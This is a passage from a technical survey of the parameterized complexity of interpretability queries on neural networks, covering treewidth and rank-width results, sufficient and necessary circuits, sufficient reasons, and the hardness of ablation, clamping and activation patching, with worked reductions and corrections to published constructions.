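For a fully connected network, treewidth offers no advantage over width. If two neighbouring layers have $w$ neurons each, the treewidth is at least $w$. In a network of width $w$, it is also at most $2w - 1$, because a tree decomposition can use bags that each hold two neighbouring layers. The subset-sum network of width 3 has a treewidth of at most 5, so the basic query is para-NP-hard in treewidth when activations have unlimited precision.

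Chubarian and colleagues face the same obstacle with classifiers written as polynomials with a threshold, where variables are connected if they appear in the same term. A single neuron is a polynomial without products, so its treewidth is 0, but some neurons still require exponentially large *ordered binary decision diagrams*, which are flowcharts that read the variables in a fixed order. Chubarian and colleagues therefore construct diagrams that are only approximately correct for classifiers of small treewidth.

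They also show that treewidth depends on how one writes a function. In one of their examples, a function can be written as a polynomial of treewidth 1, but if negative coefficients are not allowed, the treewidth must grow in proportion to the number of variables. Similarly, two networks that compute the same function can have very different treewidths, so a bound for one does not carry over to the other.

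### From logic gates to neurons

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani et al., 2025) gives the most general positive result. It applies to Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates rather than circuits in the interpretability sense. The gates compute AND, OR and NOT, and a constant number may be majority gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. For these networks, finding the smallest set of input features that guarantees an output is FPT in *rank-width*, and so is finding the smallest set whose change can flip the output.

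Rank-width is defined by repeatedly splitting the vertices of a graph into smaller groups. For each split, a table of 0s and 1s records which vertices on one side are joined to which on the other. The rank of this table is the number of linearly independent rows, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Each way of splitting the graph has a largest rank, and the rank-width is the smallest such value over all ways of splitting it. A graph of treewidth $t$ has rank-width at most $3 \cdot 2^{t-1}$, so the queries are also FPT in treewidth. They are FPT in clique-width too, because this older measure is never smaller than rank-width.

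Rank-width can also be small in dense graphs. The graph of a fully connected network has a rank-width of at most 2, however wide the layers are, because the connections follow a regular pattern. But this graph omits the weights and thresholds. If each neuron is a majority gate, the network has too many such gates for the theorem to apply.

The proof expresses the query in *monadic second-order logic*, whose formulas can refer to single gates and to sets of gates. Courcelle's theorem (1990) shows that any graph property with such a formula can be tested in FPT time with treewidth as the parameter. Ordyniak and colleagues use a later version that covers rank-width, lets formulas compare set sizes with fixed numbers, and finds the smallest set that satisfies a formula.

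Let $A$ be the set of gates whose value is 1. The formula requires, for example, that an AND gate belong to $A$ exactly when all the gates feeding it do. It also requires that every input with the chosen feature values give the same output. Each majority gate needs its own clause, so the formula has constant length only if the number of majority gates is constant.

The theorem also applies to ensembles of decision trees, which need only one majority gate for the vote. If we remove one gate for each leaf that predicts the rarer outcome, the rest of each tree's gate network has treewidth 1. The queries are therefore FPT in the number of trees and the number of these leaves together. These queries include finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction, which is NP-hard even for a single tree if its size is unlimited.

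As published, these results cover only the choice of input features. A small change to the formula extends them to the choice of gates. Let $K$ be the set of gates that we keep, including all inputs and the output. The condition for an AND gate $g$ becomes

$$g \in A \iff g \in K \text{ and every gate feeding } g \text{ is in } A,$$

and the other gates change in the same way, so that deleted gates have the value 0. The formula then requires the output to match that of the full network, and the theorem finds the smallest $K$. Its length is still constant, so the sufficient-circuit query is FPT in rank-width for these gate networks. The global query is too, because the formula can also refer to all possible sets of active inputs.

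To apply this to neurons, we have to replace each one with gates. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, do so for neurons with 0/1 inputs and a step function. One of their examples is a neuron that outputs 1 if

$$1.15A + 0.95B - 1.05C \ge 0.52.$$

It computes the same function as $A + B - C \ge 1$, which requires at least one of $A$ and $B$ to be 1 when $C$ is 0, and both to be 1 when $C$ is 1. A neuron with $n$ inputs and whole-number weights becomes a decision diagram whose size is at most proportional to $n$ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights and threshold. For arbitrary weights, the bound grows as $2^{n/2}$. Shi and colleagues report that rounding the weights to a fixed precision let them handle hundreds of features, while earlier work had handled dozens.

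These diagrams can increase the treewidth because they carry a running total from one input to the next. But if each neuron has at most $d$ incoming connections, the number of gates it needs is bounded in terms of $d$, so we can replace the neuron with all its gates in each bag that contains it. The formula must then delete a neuron's gates together, which is possible if it marks the gate that gives the neuron's output. For networks with 0/1 activations, the sufficient-circuit query is therefore FPT in treewidth and $d$ together.

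The logical theorem does not give a practical program, because the function $f$ in results of this type is usually a tower of exponentials. A direct search over the bags takes much less computation for the one-input query. For each neuron in a bag, it records whether the neuron is deleted and, if not, its assumed value and how many active inputs it has received so far. A neuron with three incoming connections of weight 1 has nine possible states. The search then needs up to about 530,000 entries per bag at treewidth 5 and 31 billion at treewidth 10, regardless of the total number of neurons.

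## One input, several inputs, or all inputs

The table algorithm for low-precision networks slows down with every input added to its list. A query about a single image puts one input on that list, even if the network has 784 input neurons. The number of input neurons determines the length of the list only in global queries, where $i$ Boolean input neurons give $2^i$ inputs to cover.

### A single input is already hard

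The basic query is NP-complete even for one input, since the clique network receives only the value 1. It remains NP-complete for a longer list, because checking a circuit on $q$ inputs takes $q$ runs. Cutting a test set from 10,000 examples to one makes each check 10,000 times faster, but the search through subsets of neurons remains. Shortening the list may also make the smallest sufficient circuit smaller, but never larger, because a circuit that is sufficient for the whole list is sufficient for every part of it.

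Choosing a convenient input does not make the search easier either. In the clique network, we can set the weights out of the input neuron to 0 and give every point neuron a bias of 1. The point neurons then have the value 1 on every input, Boolean or real, and the search is as hard as before.

### All inputs and the shortest tautology

A global query is a search for a circuit $C$ of at most $u$ neurons such that $C(x) = M(x)$ for every input $x$. One failing input proves that a proposed circuit is wrong, but nobody knows of comparably short evidence that a circuit is right. The query is in Sigma-2 because it has the form "does a circuit exist that passes a test for all inputs". Adolfi and colleagues prove that it is Sigma-2-complete by a reduction from a problem about logical formulas.

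Each formula consists of terms joined by "or", and each term consists of variables or their negations joined by "and". This is called disjunctive normal form (DNF). A formula is a *tautology* if it is true for every assignment. Given a tautology and a number $k$, the problem is to decide whether some $k$ of its terms already form a tautology. (The reduction uses terms of three variables each, but shorter terms are enough for an example.) Take

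$$(x \wedge y) \vee (x \wedge \neg y) \vee \neg x \vee x.$$

| $x$, $y$ | True terms |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | $\neg x$ |
| 0, 1 | $\neg x$ |
| 1, 0 | $x \wedge \neg y$ and $x$ |
| 1, 1 | $x \wedge y$ and $x$ |

The two terms $\neg x$ and $x$ are enough. If we drop $x$ first, we need all three of the others. Dropping terms one at a time can therefore miss the shortest answer, just as dropping neurons one at a time can.

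For a formula with $v$ variables and $m$ terms, the network has five layers.

1. The input layer has one neuron for each variable.
2. The second layer has two neurons for each variable. One copies its value and the other negates it.
3. The third layer has an AND neuron for each term, plus one *gadget neuron* that adds up all the neurons of the second layer.
4. The fourth layer has another neuron for each term, which computes the AND of the term's neuron and the gadget neuron.
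5. The output neuron is 1 if any neuron of the fourth layer is active.

Because the formula is a tautology, this network outputs 1 on every input.

The gadget neuron forces a circuit to keep the whole second layer. On any input, exactly one of the two second-layer neurons for each variable is active, so the layer's sum is $v$ and the gadget neuron, with a bias of $-(v-1)$, has the value 1. If a circuit lacks one of the second-layer neurons, the sum is only $v - 1$ on an input that would have activated it. The gadget neuron then has the value 0, the fourth layer is inactive, and the circuit outputs 0 instead of 1. Without the gadget neuron, a circuit could leave out second-layer neurons by choosing terms with few different variables, and its size would no longer reflect the number of terms.

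Adolfi and colleagues print the gadget's bias as $v - 1$, without a leading minus sign, but the construction fails with that value. With at least three variables, the gadget neuron would have a value of at least 2 even in a circuit with no second-layer neurons. A single fourth-layer neuron would then compute at least 0 + 2 − 1 = 1. A circuit of $v + 3$ neurons would therefore output 1 on every input, whatever the formula, so the size of the smallest circuit would not depend on the terms. The rest of their proof relies on the negative value, so the missing sign is probably a misprint.

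With the correct sign, every sufficient circuit contains the input neurons, the second layer, the gadget neuron and the output neuron, for a total of $3v + 2$ neurons. A size bound of $3v + 2k + 2$ then allows $k$ terms with two neurons each. The circuit outputs 1 on every input exactly when those $k$ terms form a tautology.

Finding a circuit in the same network is easy for a single input, because one true term is enough and we can find it by evaluating the terms one by one. The difficulty here comes entirely from requiring one circuit to work for every input.

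### What a passed test set leaves open

The example formula gives a network of 16 neurons, and for $k = 2$ the size bound is 12. One circuit of 12 neurons keeps the terms $\neg x$ and $x$, and it is correct on all four inputs. Another keeps $\neg x$ and $x \wedge \neg y$, and it is wrong only when $x$ and $y$ are both 1. Testing only the other three inputs would not distinguish the two circuits.

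A wrong circuit can be much harder to catch when the network has more input neurons. Consider a network with $n$ input neurons and two hidden neurons for each of them, one that copies the input and one that negates it. The output is 1 if any hidden neuron is active, so the network always outputs 1. A circuit that keeps one hidden neuron from each pair fails on exactly one input, the one that sets all the kept neurons to 0. With 30 input neurons, ten thousand random tests have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including that input. There are $2^n$ such circuits, and each fails on a different input, so rejecting all of them requires testing all $2^n$ inputs.

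In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) use the same principle to study how many labelled examples are needed to determine a function. A *certificate* is a set of examples such that every model in some class that fits them agrees with the target on all inputs. Their main theorem covers networks of threshold gates with at least two layers of gates. If the target needs at most $s$ gates and the class includes all networks of the same depth with up to $s + 1$ gates, then every certificate must contain all $2^n$ inputs.

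The proof uses the extra gate to build a wrong model for each input. The gate detects that input and overrides the output through a large weight, while the rest of the network works as before. Each wrong model is wrong only on its own input, so each example eliminates at most one of them. Without the extra gate, when the class is limited to $s$ gates, some of these targets have certificates of polynomial size. For transformers, one more attention head and six more coordinates in the vectors passed between layers have the same effect as the extra gate.

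These bounds apply to someone who sees only inputs and outputs and must consider every model of a given size. In circuit discovery, the analyst knows the weights and considers only parts of one network, so the bounds do not apply directly. But the network of copying and negating neurons shows that testing the parts of a single network can run into the same obstacle.

Random tests are more useful if some errors are acceptable. Suppose a search chooses among $N$ circuits, and consider those that are wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. Each of them passes $m$ independent random tests with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, so the probability that any of them passes is less than

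$$N(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

If the network has 1,000 hidden neurons and the circuit may keep at most eight, about 4,900 tests bring this below 1 per cent for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. If the circuit may have any size, it takes about 70,000 tests. The guarantee covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. With 30 Boolean input neurons, an error rate of 1 per cent still allows more than ten million failures. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis show that, for their models, polynomially many examples are enough to achieve a fixed error rate, but limiting the number of errors to a polynomial takes exponentially many.

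Their experiments suggest that trained models can have rare errors of this kind too. For each of three number lengths (8, 10 and 12 bits), they trained 150 transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is correct. The models passed training and validation checks that each covered up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. On a larger held-out set, one model for 8-bit numbers, ten for 10-bit and 44 for 12-bit still made errors.

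At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty models failed on the same held-out example. Ten well-chosen examples would have exposed them all, but a 95 per cent chance of doing so by random sampling required 3,010,601 examples, about 96 per cent of the held-out set. Sampling only from examples where errors were likely helped, although one faulty 12-bit model made no errors on those examples. These were separately trained models, not circuits within one network, so the experiment does not measure how often the problem arises in circuit discovery.

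A verifier can search for inputs on which a circuit fails instead of relying on sampling to find one. Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and connect both to the same input neurons. The verifier then checks whether any input near the listed ones makes the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance. This check covers more inputs than a test set but fewer than a global query. They report that even infinitesimal changes to an input can break circuits chosen by sampling.

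One could also combine a local search with a verifier. The search finds a smallest circuit for a short list of inputs, and the verifier looks for an input on which that circuit fails. If it finds one, that input is added to the list and the search runs again. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the circuit is a smallest global circuit, because any circuit that works on all inputs also works on the list and so can't be smaller. Each round still requires solving two hard problems, and the number of rounds can be exponential.

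### Few input neurons

When the number of Boolean input neurons is fixed, an algorithm can check a circuit on every input in polynomial time. The circuit is then a short proof of a "yes" answer, so the global query drops from Sigma-2 to NP.

| Boolean input neurons | One given input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | NP-complete | Sigma-2-complete |
| At most a fixed number | NP-complete | NP-complete |

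The complexity drops no further, because the clique reduction needs only one input neuron. For the same reason, both queries stay W[1]-hard with a single input neuron, even when the other small quantities in that construction are also bounded. Bounding the number of input neurons limits the computation needed to check each circuit, but not the number of circuits.

### Sufficient reasons

The same bound helps much more when the query selects input features instead of neurons, as in the search for a small sufficient reason. This query is local because it explains one prediction, but it covers many inputs because the chosen features must fix the output whatever values the other features take.

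Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that finding the smallest sufficient reason is Sigma-2-complete for MLPs. Even checking a proposed reason is coNP-complete. Both problems are easy for a single neuron with a step function, because we can rank the features by how strongly they support the current output and keep the top ones.

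With $i$ Boolean input neurons, the query is FPT in $i$. An algorithm first runs the network on all $2^i$ inputs. It then checks each set of features that might be left free, from smallest to largest. A set is unsafe if flipping all its features changes the output, or if removing one feature leaves an unsafe set. The features outside the largest safe set are the smallest sufficient reason. For 20 features, this takes about a million runs and ten million lookups, regardless of how many hidden neurons the network has.

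Bounding width gives the same result if width includes the input layer, but bounding hidden width alone is not enough. Suppose the first hidden layer has a single neuron that adds up the numbers $a_j$ of the active inputs, and two neurons in the next layer measure how far this sum lies above or below a positive target $T$. The output is 1 only if both distances are 0. For the input with all features at 0, the empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when no selection of the numbers adds up to $T$. This is the complement of subset sum, so the query is coNP-hard even when no hidden layer has more than two neurons.

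Bounding depth does not help, because Adolfi and colleagues' reduction uses only one hidden layer. Each point of the graph becomes an input neuron, each line becomes a hidden neuron, and all features of the given input are 1. For the house graph and $k = 3$, holding A, B and C at 1 keeps three lines active whatever D and E are, so the output stays at 1. Any other three points leave at most two lines active when the remaining features are 0, which is too few to keep the output at 1. So a sufficient reason of three features exists exactly because the house contains a triangle.

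This makes the query W[1]-hard even if depth, the number of outputs, the largest weight, the largest bias and the size of the reason are all small. Together with the positive results, this hardness result settles every combination of the quantities considered. The query is FPT if the combination includes the number of input neurons, the width or the total number of neurons, and otherwise it is not FPT unless FPT equals W[1].

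In earlier work, Barceló and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to use parameterized complexity to compare the interpretability of shallow and deep networks. Their comparison covered a different query, the *minimum change required*, which asks for the fewest features whose values must change to change the output. It was also limited to MLPs whose weights and biases have few digits, so it doesn't establish that shallow networks are easier to interpret in general.

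For these networks, they placed the query in a hierarchy of classes called W(Maj), in which higher levels correspond to deeper networks of majority gates. For networks with $3t + 3$ layers, the query is hard for level $t$ and belongs to level $3t + 7$. If all levels of the hierarchy are distinct, the query is strictly harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6. This result does not show that the query is FPT for shallow networks, so it is compatible with the hardness of sufficient reasons at one hidden layer.

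### Features that matter on some input

In the global version of the feature query, a set of features is sufficient if any two inputs that agree on those features receive the same output. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) compared local and global explanations for decision diagrams, single neurons and MLPs, and found that one is often strictly harder than the other. The global query is harder for circuits but easier for the features of an MLP, where it is coNP-complete and the local query is Sigma-2-complete.

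The reason is that the global query has a single smallest sufficient set. Suppose $I$ and $J$ are both sufficient sets, and two inputs $x$ and $x'$ agree on the features that $I$ and $J$ share. A third input can take its values from $x$ on $I$ and from $x'$ everywhere else. It agrees with $x$ on $I$ and with $x'$ on $J$, so all three inputs have the same output. The shared features are therefore sufficient by themselves. The smallest set is thus the intersection of all sufficient sets, and it contains exactly the features that can change the output on some input.

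Local reasons do not combine in this way. If the output is 1 exactly when at least one of two features is 1, then on the input (1, 1) either feature alone is a sufficient reason, but their intersection, the empty set, is not. Circuits do not combine in this way either. In the example formula, the terms $\neg x$ and $x$ form one global circuit, and the other terms together with $\neg x$ form a second, but the only term they share, $\neg x$, is not a global circuit by itself.

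The argument for features also fails if some combinations of values never occur, because the third input may be one of them. For example, if the only possible inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1) and they have different outputs, either feature alone is sufficient. Simas proves that finding a small sufficient set becomes Sigma-2-complete when a compact description specifies which inputs are possible.

A test set always has gaps of this kind. On the held-out images for the digit classifier that Simas examined, five sets of eleven image blocks tied for the smallest. Over all combinations, the smallest set is unique and has fifteen blocks, including four missing from the eleven-block set selected on the held-out images. For each of those four, one pair of inputs that differ only in that block and receive different predictions was enough to show that the block matters, but showing that the sixteenth block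 never matters required an argument about every combination.

### Real-valued inputs

Enumeration works because a Boolean input neuron has only two possible values. Ten inputs of 8 bits each have about $10^{24}$ combinations, and real-valued inputs cannot be listed. But an algorithm can instead go through the regions of input space where the output before the final step function is linear. In a one-input network, each region is an interval where the graph of that output is a straight line.

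*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* describes such an algorithm, which solves a linear program in each region. With $d$ real inputs and $h$ hidden layers of at most $n$ neurons, it takes $n^{hd}$ steps, up to a polynomial factor. One hidden layer of 100 neurons can divide a ten-dimensional input space into about $2 \times 10^{13}$ regions, compared with the 1,024 combinations of ten Boolean inputs.

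For a fixed number of layers, verification is therefore in XP with $d$ as the parameter. It is W[1]-hard in $d$ even with one hidden layer. The proof reduces from a version of the clique problem in which each vertex has one of $k$ colours and the clique must contain one vertex of each colour. The network has one real-valued input per colour, and the input's value indicates which vertex of that colour to choose.

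The main difficulty is testing pairs of points without adding an input for each point. The reduction numbers the points with a *Sidon set*, in which no two pairs have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, while 1, 2, 3 and 4 do not, because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3. The sum of two inputs then identifies the pair, so a hidden neuron can test for a line between the two points from this sum alone. The network needs only $k$ inputs, however many points the graph has.

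With $h$ hidden layers, the problem is W[$h$]-hard. The classes W[2], W[3] and so on are successively larger, and most theorists believe they are successively harder. If the number of layers is unlimited, verification is NP-hard even with a single real input, as the result on width-4 networks showed. Only the further claim that the exponent must grow in proportion to $d$ depended on the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis.

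This hardness carries over to checking a circuit. In the network built from a coloured graph, the sum before the output bias reaches a known value $B$ if the clique exists and stays at or below $B - 1$ otherwise. We set the output bias to $-(B - 1/2)$ and move any positive constant in the original output into a hidden neuron that always has the value 1. The circuit without hidden neurons then outputs 0 everywhere, so it matches the network on all real inputs exactly when the graph has no such clique. Checking this circuit is therefore coW[1]-hard in the number of real inputs, whereas with $d$ Boolean inputs it takes only $2^d$ comparisons.

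## Removing, fixing and patching neurons

A sufficient circuit has to work with the rest of the network removed. Analysts more often leave the network running and change a few neurons inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the general operation, called activation patching. The analyst replaces the values of some components with reference values, lets the rest of the computation proceed normally, and measures how much the output changes. The reference values usually come from a run on a different input, though some analysts use zero or an average instead.

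This procedure scores a set of components that someone has already chosen, whereas answering a circuit query requires finding the set. Adolfi and colleagues define four such queries, each with a limit $k$ on the number of neurons.

- *Ablation.* Find neurons whose removal changes the output on a given input $x$. The answer shows what the output depends on in the network as it stands.
- *Clamping.* Find neurons such that fixing them all at a given value $r$ changes the output on $x$. The answer shows which neurons can override the computation. Clamping to 0 has the same effect as removal.
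- *Patching.* Given a second input $y$, find hidden neurons that carry over its output. The network runs on $x$, but these neurons take the values they have on $y$, and the output must equal $M(y)$. The answer shows where one could steer the network from one behaviour to the other.
- *Necessary circuit.* Find a set of neurons that includes at least one member of every sufficient circuit. Removing this set breaks the behaviour however the network produces it, backups included.

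In the toy network, the hidden neurons $p$, $q$ and $r$ have the values 1, 1 and 2 on the input 1, and the output neuron subtracts 1 from their sum. The smallest answers are:

| Query | Smallest answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation on $x = 1$ | $r$ and either $p$ or $q$ | the output neuron computes 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Clamping to 1 on $x = 0$ | the input neuron | the network then behaves as it does on input 1 |
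| Patching from $y = 1$ into $x = 0$ | $r$ | the output neuron computes 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Necessary circuit on $x = 1$ | $r$ and either $p$ or $q$ | the remaining neuron is not sufficient |

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers patch language models in three runs. They run the model on a clean prompt, then on a corrupted prompt that lacks the relevant information, and then again on one of these prompts with a component's value replaced by its value from the other run. Putting a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary, and putting a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. The formal query covers both directions, depending on which prompt is $y$, but it requires the model's output to switch completely to its output for $y$.

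Read literally, Adolfi and colleagues' definition of patching also holds every other neuron at its value from $x$, so a patch in an early layer could never change the output. In their proofs, the later neurons are recomputed after the patch, as they are in practice.

### Patching one neuron in a star

The hardness proof for patching starts from the *dominating set* problem, which is to decide, given a graph and a number $k$, whether the graph has $k$ points such that every other point is joined to at least one of them. In a star with one centre and four outer points, the centre alone is a dominating set.

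The network for this graph has 21 neurons in five layers.

1. The input layer has one neuron for each of the five points.
2. The second layer has a hidden copy of each input neuron.
3. The third layer has an AND neuron for each point. It is active if the copies for that point and all its neighbours are active. The centre's AND neuron therefore has five incoming connections and a bias of −4, and each outer point's has two and a bias of −1.
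4. The fourth layer has a NOT neuron for each AND neuron.
5. The output neuron is the AND of the five NOT neurons, with a bias of −4.

The input $x$ sets every point to 1, and $y$ sets every point to 0.

| | Run on $x$ | Run on $y$ | $x$ with the centre patched | $x$ with one outer point patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active copies | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Active AND neurons | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Active NOT neurons | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
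| Output neuron computes | 0 − 4 = −4 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Patching the centre's copy is enough because all five AND neurons depend on it. Patching all four outer points also works, but patching only three of them does not. A search that releases patched neurons one at a time can therefore stop at those four and again miss the smallest answer.

For any graph, patching a set of copies makes the output 1 exactly when the corresponding points form a dominating set, because every AND neuron must have at least one of its inputs patched. Patching an AND or NOT neuron directly offers no advantage, because it covers only one point, and patching that point's copy covers the same point and possibly others.

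The number of patched neurons, $k$, equals the size of the dominating set, and the network has five layers for every graph. An algorithm that found patches in time $f(k) \cdot n^c$ would therefore find dominating sets in time of the same form, even if $f$ also depended on depth. Dominating set is W[2]-hard with respect to $k$, so patching is too. Since W[2] contains W[1], an FPT algorithm for patching would imply that FPT equals W[1]. The converse is not known, so a proof that FPT equals W[1] would not by itself make patching tractable.

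Each test for a clique involves only two of the chosen points, whereas each test for a dominating set checks whether at least one of possibly very many neighbours was chosen. The star network performs these tests in its third and fourth layers, and the output neuron requires all of them to succeed.

The same network also works for the global query, in which one patch must produce $M(y)$ for every possible $x$. A dominating patch switches off every AND neuron for every $x$, and any other patch fails on the input with all points set to 1. Adolfi and colleagues instead modify the network, giving every copy the constant value 1. As printed, that step breaks the proof, because $x$ and $y$ then produce the same output and any patch satisfies the query.

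### Neurons that hold each other in check

Adolfi and colleagues again reduce from the clique problem for ablation. Their earlier clique network required keeping enough neurons to preserve an output of 1. In this one, the output starts at 0 and the task is to delete neurons until it becomes 1, so a deletion has to switch something on.

Each point of the graph has two neurons, both with the value 1, that feed a third. One feeds it with weight 1 and the other with weight −2, so the third neuron's value is $\max(0, 1 - 2) = 0$. Deleting the neuron with the negative weight raises this value to 1. The line neurons and the output neuron then work as before.

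The house graph gives a network of 23 neurons. For $k = 3$, deleting the suppressors of A, B and C activates the lines AB, AC and BC, and the output neuron computes 3 − 2 = 1. Any other three deletions activate at most two lines. In general, activating $k(k-1)/2$ lines requires at least $k$ active points, and each point needs its own deletion, so the $k$ deleted neurons must be the suppressors of a clique.

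This network also shows why testing neurons one at a time can be misleading. Deleting any single hidden neuron leaves the output neuron at −2. A method that ranks neurons by their individual effects would give every hidden neuron a score of zero, although three of them together control the output.

Local ablation is the complement of local robustness over the whole network. The global queries are not complements, because global ablation requires one set of neurons whose removal changes the output on every input, while global robustness requires that no permitted removal change the output on any input.

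The hardness proof for clamping needs only one hidden layer. The input neurons represent the graph's vertices and have a bias of −2, which keeps them at 0 on every Boolean input. The hidden neurons represent its edges. Clamping the vertices of a clique to 1 activates its edges and flips the output. The proof does not account for clamping edge neurons directly. For $k = 3$, clamping any three edge neurons flips the output, whether or not the graph contains a triangle. For $k \geq 4$, a clique has more edges than vertices, so this shortcut no longer works and the hardness result still holds.

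The hardness of the problem for networks with a single hidden layer depends on allowing input neurons to be clamped. If only hidden neurons may be clamped and there is one output neuron, the sorting method for these networks finds the best set.

Ablation and clamping are W[2]-hard in $k$, as patching is. Adolfi and colleagues list them only as W[1]-hard, but that difference comes from the choice of reduction and doesn't mean that patching is the harder search. In the star network, patching gives the centre's copy the value 0, and deleting the copy or clamping it to 0 has the same effect. Adolfi and colleagues use almost the same network for their results on approximating ablation and clamping, and the W[2]-hardness of both follows from it.

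### Sets that meet every sufficient circuit

The clique network for the house gives an example of a necessary circuit when its output bias is set to 0, so that one active line is enough. Each line neuron then forms a minimal sufficient circuit with the neurons for its two ends and the input and output neurons. There are six of these circuits, and every other sufficient circuit contains one of them. The neurons for B, C and D form a necessary circuit because each of the six contains at least one of them. No two hidden neurons are enough to do this.

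The definition has to exclude the input and output neurons, although Adolfi and colleagues do not say so. Otherwise the output neuron alone would always be a correct but useless answer, because every sufficient circuit contains it.

The general reduction is from hitting set. It builds a network with an object neuron for each object, an AND neuron for each set of objects, and an output neuron that is active if any set neuron is. A sufficient circuit must contain at least one set neuron and all of that set's object neurons. To intersect every sufficient circuit, $N$ must contain the set neuron or one of the object neurons for each set. Any set neuron in $N$ can be replaced with one of its object neurons, so the smallest necessary circuits have the same size as the smallest hitting sets.

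For this to work, the neuron for a set $c$ needs a bias of $-(|c| - 1)$. Adolfi and colleagues give $-|c|$, but with that bias the neuron would output 0 even when all the objects in $c$ are present. The whole network would then output 0, so a circuit without hidden neurons would be sufficient, and no set of hidden neurons could intersect it.

In the house example every set has two objects, so the problem is vertex cover, which is FPT in $k$. But hitting set with no limit on set size is W[2]-hard in $k$, so finding a necessary circuit is too, although Adolfi and colleagues state only W[1]-hardness.

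The definition of a necessary circuit is weaker than its description as the neurons that all circuits for a behaviour share. In the house network, B, C and D together form a necessary circuit, although no hidden neuron belongs to all six minimal circuits.

Circuits in trained language models may overlap more. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the prompt, and varied how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits differed in structure, but in the four larger models a core of connections shared across most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. This core is a sensible place to look for a necessary circuit. But 15 circuits per model are only a sample, and the chosen neurons are not necessary if even one undiscovered circuit avoids them.

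### When one deletion is enough to check necessity

If a set $N$ shares a neuron with every sufficient circuit, deleting $N$ always changes the output, since the remaining circuit contains no neuron from $N$ and so cannot be sufficient. The converse can fail, because the network without $N$ may give the wrong output while some smaller circuit inside it gives the right one.

The two queries coincide if adding neurons never breaks a sufficient circuit, as in the house network. We can then check whether $N$ is necessary with a single run without $N$. Hadad and colleagues call necessary circuits "blocking sets", and their algorithm relies on this single-run check.

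They can guarantee the property by asking more of a circuit. It must give the right output, within a tolerance, for every combination of values that the remaining neurons could take over a region of inputs. Moving a neuron into the circuit then replaces a range of possible values with one value from that range, which cannot do any harm. (The proof assumes that any mixture of possible values also counts as possible, and that the region used for patching contains the region of inputs under study.)

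Many circuits found by ordinary methods do not meet this stricter requirement. Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in four image models with the other components set to zero or to their average values. When they let those components vary over a continuous region, between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits met the requirement, depending on the model and the method.

Without the property, checking necessity is itself hard. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the necessary circuit query is NP-hard and belongs to Sigma-2, but leave its exact level open. A result on *interdiction*, the task of blocking every solution of a problem by removing a few elements, settles the level for the local query. *The Complexity of Blocking All Solutions* (Grüne and Wulf, 2025) proves that interdiction is Sigma-2-complete for many NP-complete problems, including satisfiability, clique and subset sum.

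The version for subset sum translates directly into a network. For the earlier example, with the numbers 2, 5, 6 and 9 and the target 8, the network has one hidden neuron for each number and an extra hidden neuron $v$, all with the value 1. If the kept numbers add up to $s$, the first output neuron computes $s - 7.5$ and the second computes $8.5 - s$. The neuron $v$ adds 100 to both.

Every circuit that contains $v$ outputs 1 and 1, as the full network does. A circuit without $v$ does so only if its numbers add up to exactly 8. Since $v$ is sufficient by itself, a necessary circuit must contain $v$, and it must also contain at least one number from every selection that adds up to 8. The only such selection is 2 and 6, so $v$ with either of these numbers is a smallest necessary circuit.

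In general, a necessary circuit of $k + 1$ neurons exists exactly when $k$ numbers can block every selection that reaches the target. The local query is therefore Sigma-2-complete, even with one hidden layer, one input neuron and two output neurons. Grüne and Wulf point out that no integer program of polynomial size can express problems of this kind unless NP equals Sigma-2.

Local ablation, clamping and patching are only NP-complete. One can check a proposed set of neurons by running the network a few times, so these queries can be translated into logical formulas for a SAT solver, like the basic sufficient-circuit query.

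The queries also differ in complexity when $k$ is bounded. For ablation, clamping and patching on given inputs, one can test every set of at most $k$ neurons, so these queries are in XP. The query for necessary circuits is coNP-hard even when $k = 1$. In the subset-sum network, a single neuron is enough only if no selection reaches the target, and deciding whether this holds is coNP-complete.

### Which quantities the proofs keep small

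The next table shows how quantities in the published constructions change as the graph or the collection of sets grows. If a quantity stays constant or depends only on $k$, the problem remains hard even when that quantity is bounded.

| Quantity | Ablation | Clamping | Patching | Necessary circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Input neurons | 1 | grows | grows | 1 |
| Output neurons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
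| Largest weight, ignoring sign | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest bias, ignoring sign | depends on $k$ | depends on $k$ | grows | grows |
| Neurons to find | $k$ | $k$ | $k$ | $k$ |
| Stated hardness | W[1] | W[1] | W[2] | W[1] |

Adolfi and colleagues list the bias as bounded for patching, but the output neuron's bias in that network is 1 minus the number of points, so it is not bounded. "Grows" means only that the construction does not cover the case where that quantity is bounded. Their results therefore leave open whether clamping and patching become easier when there are few input neurons.

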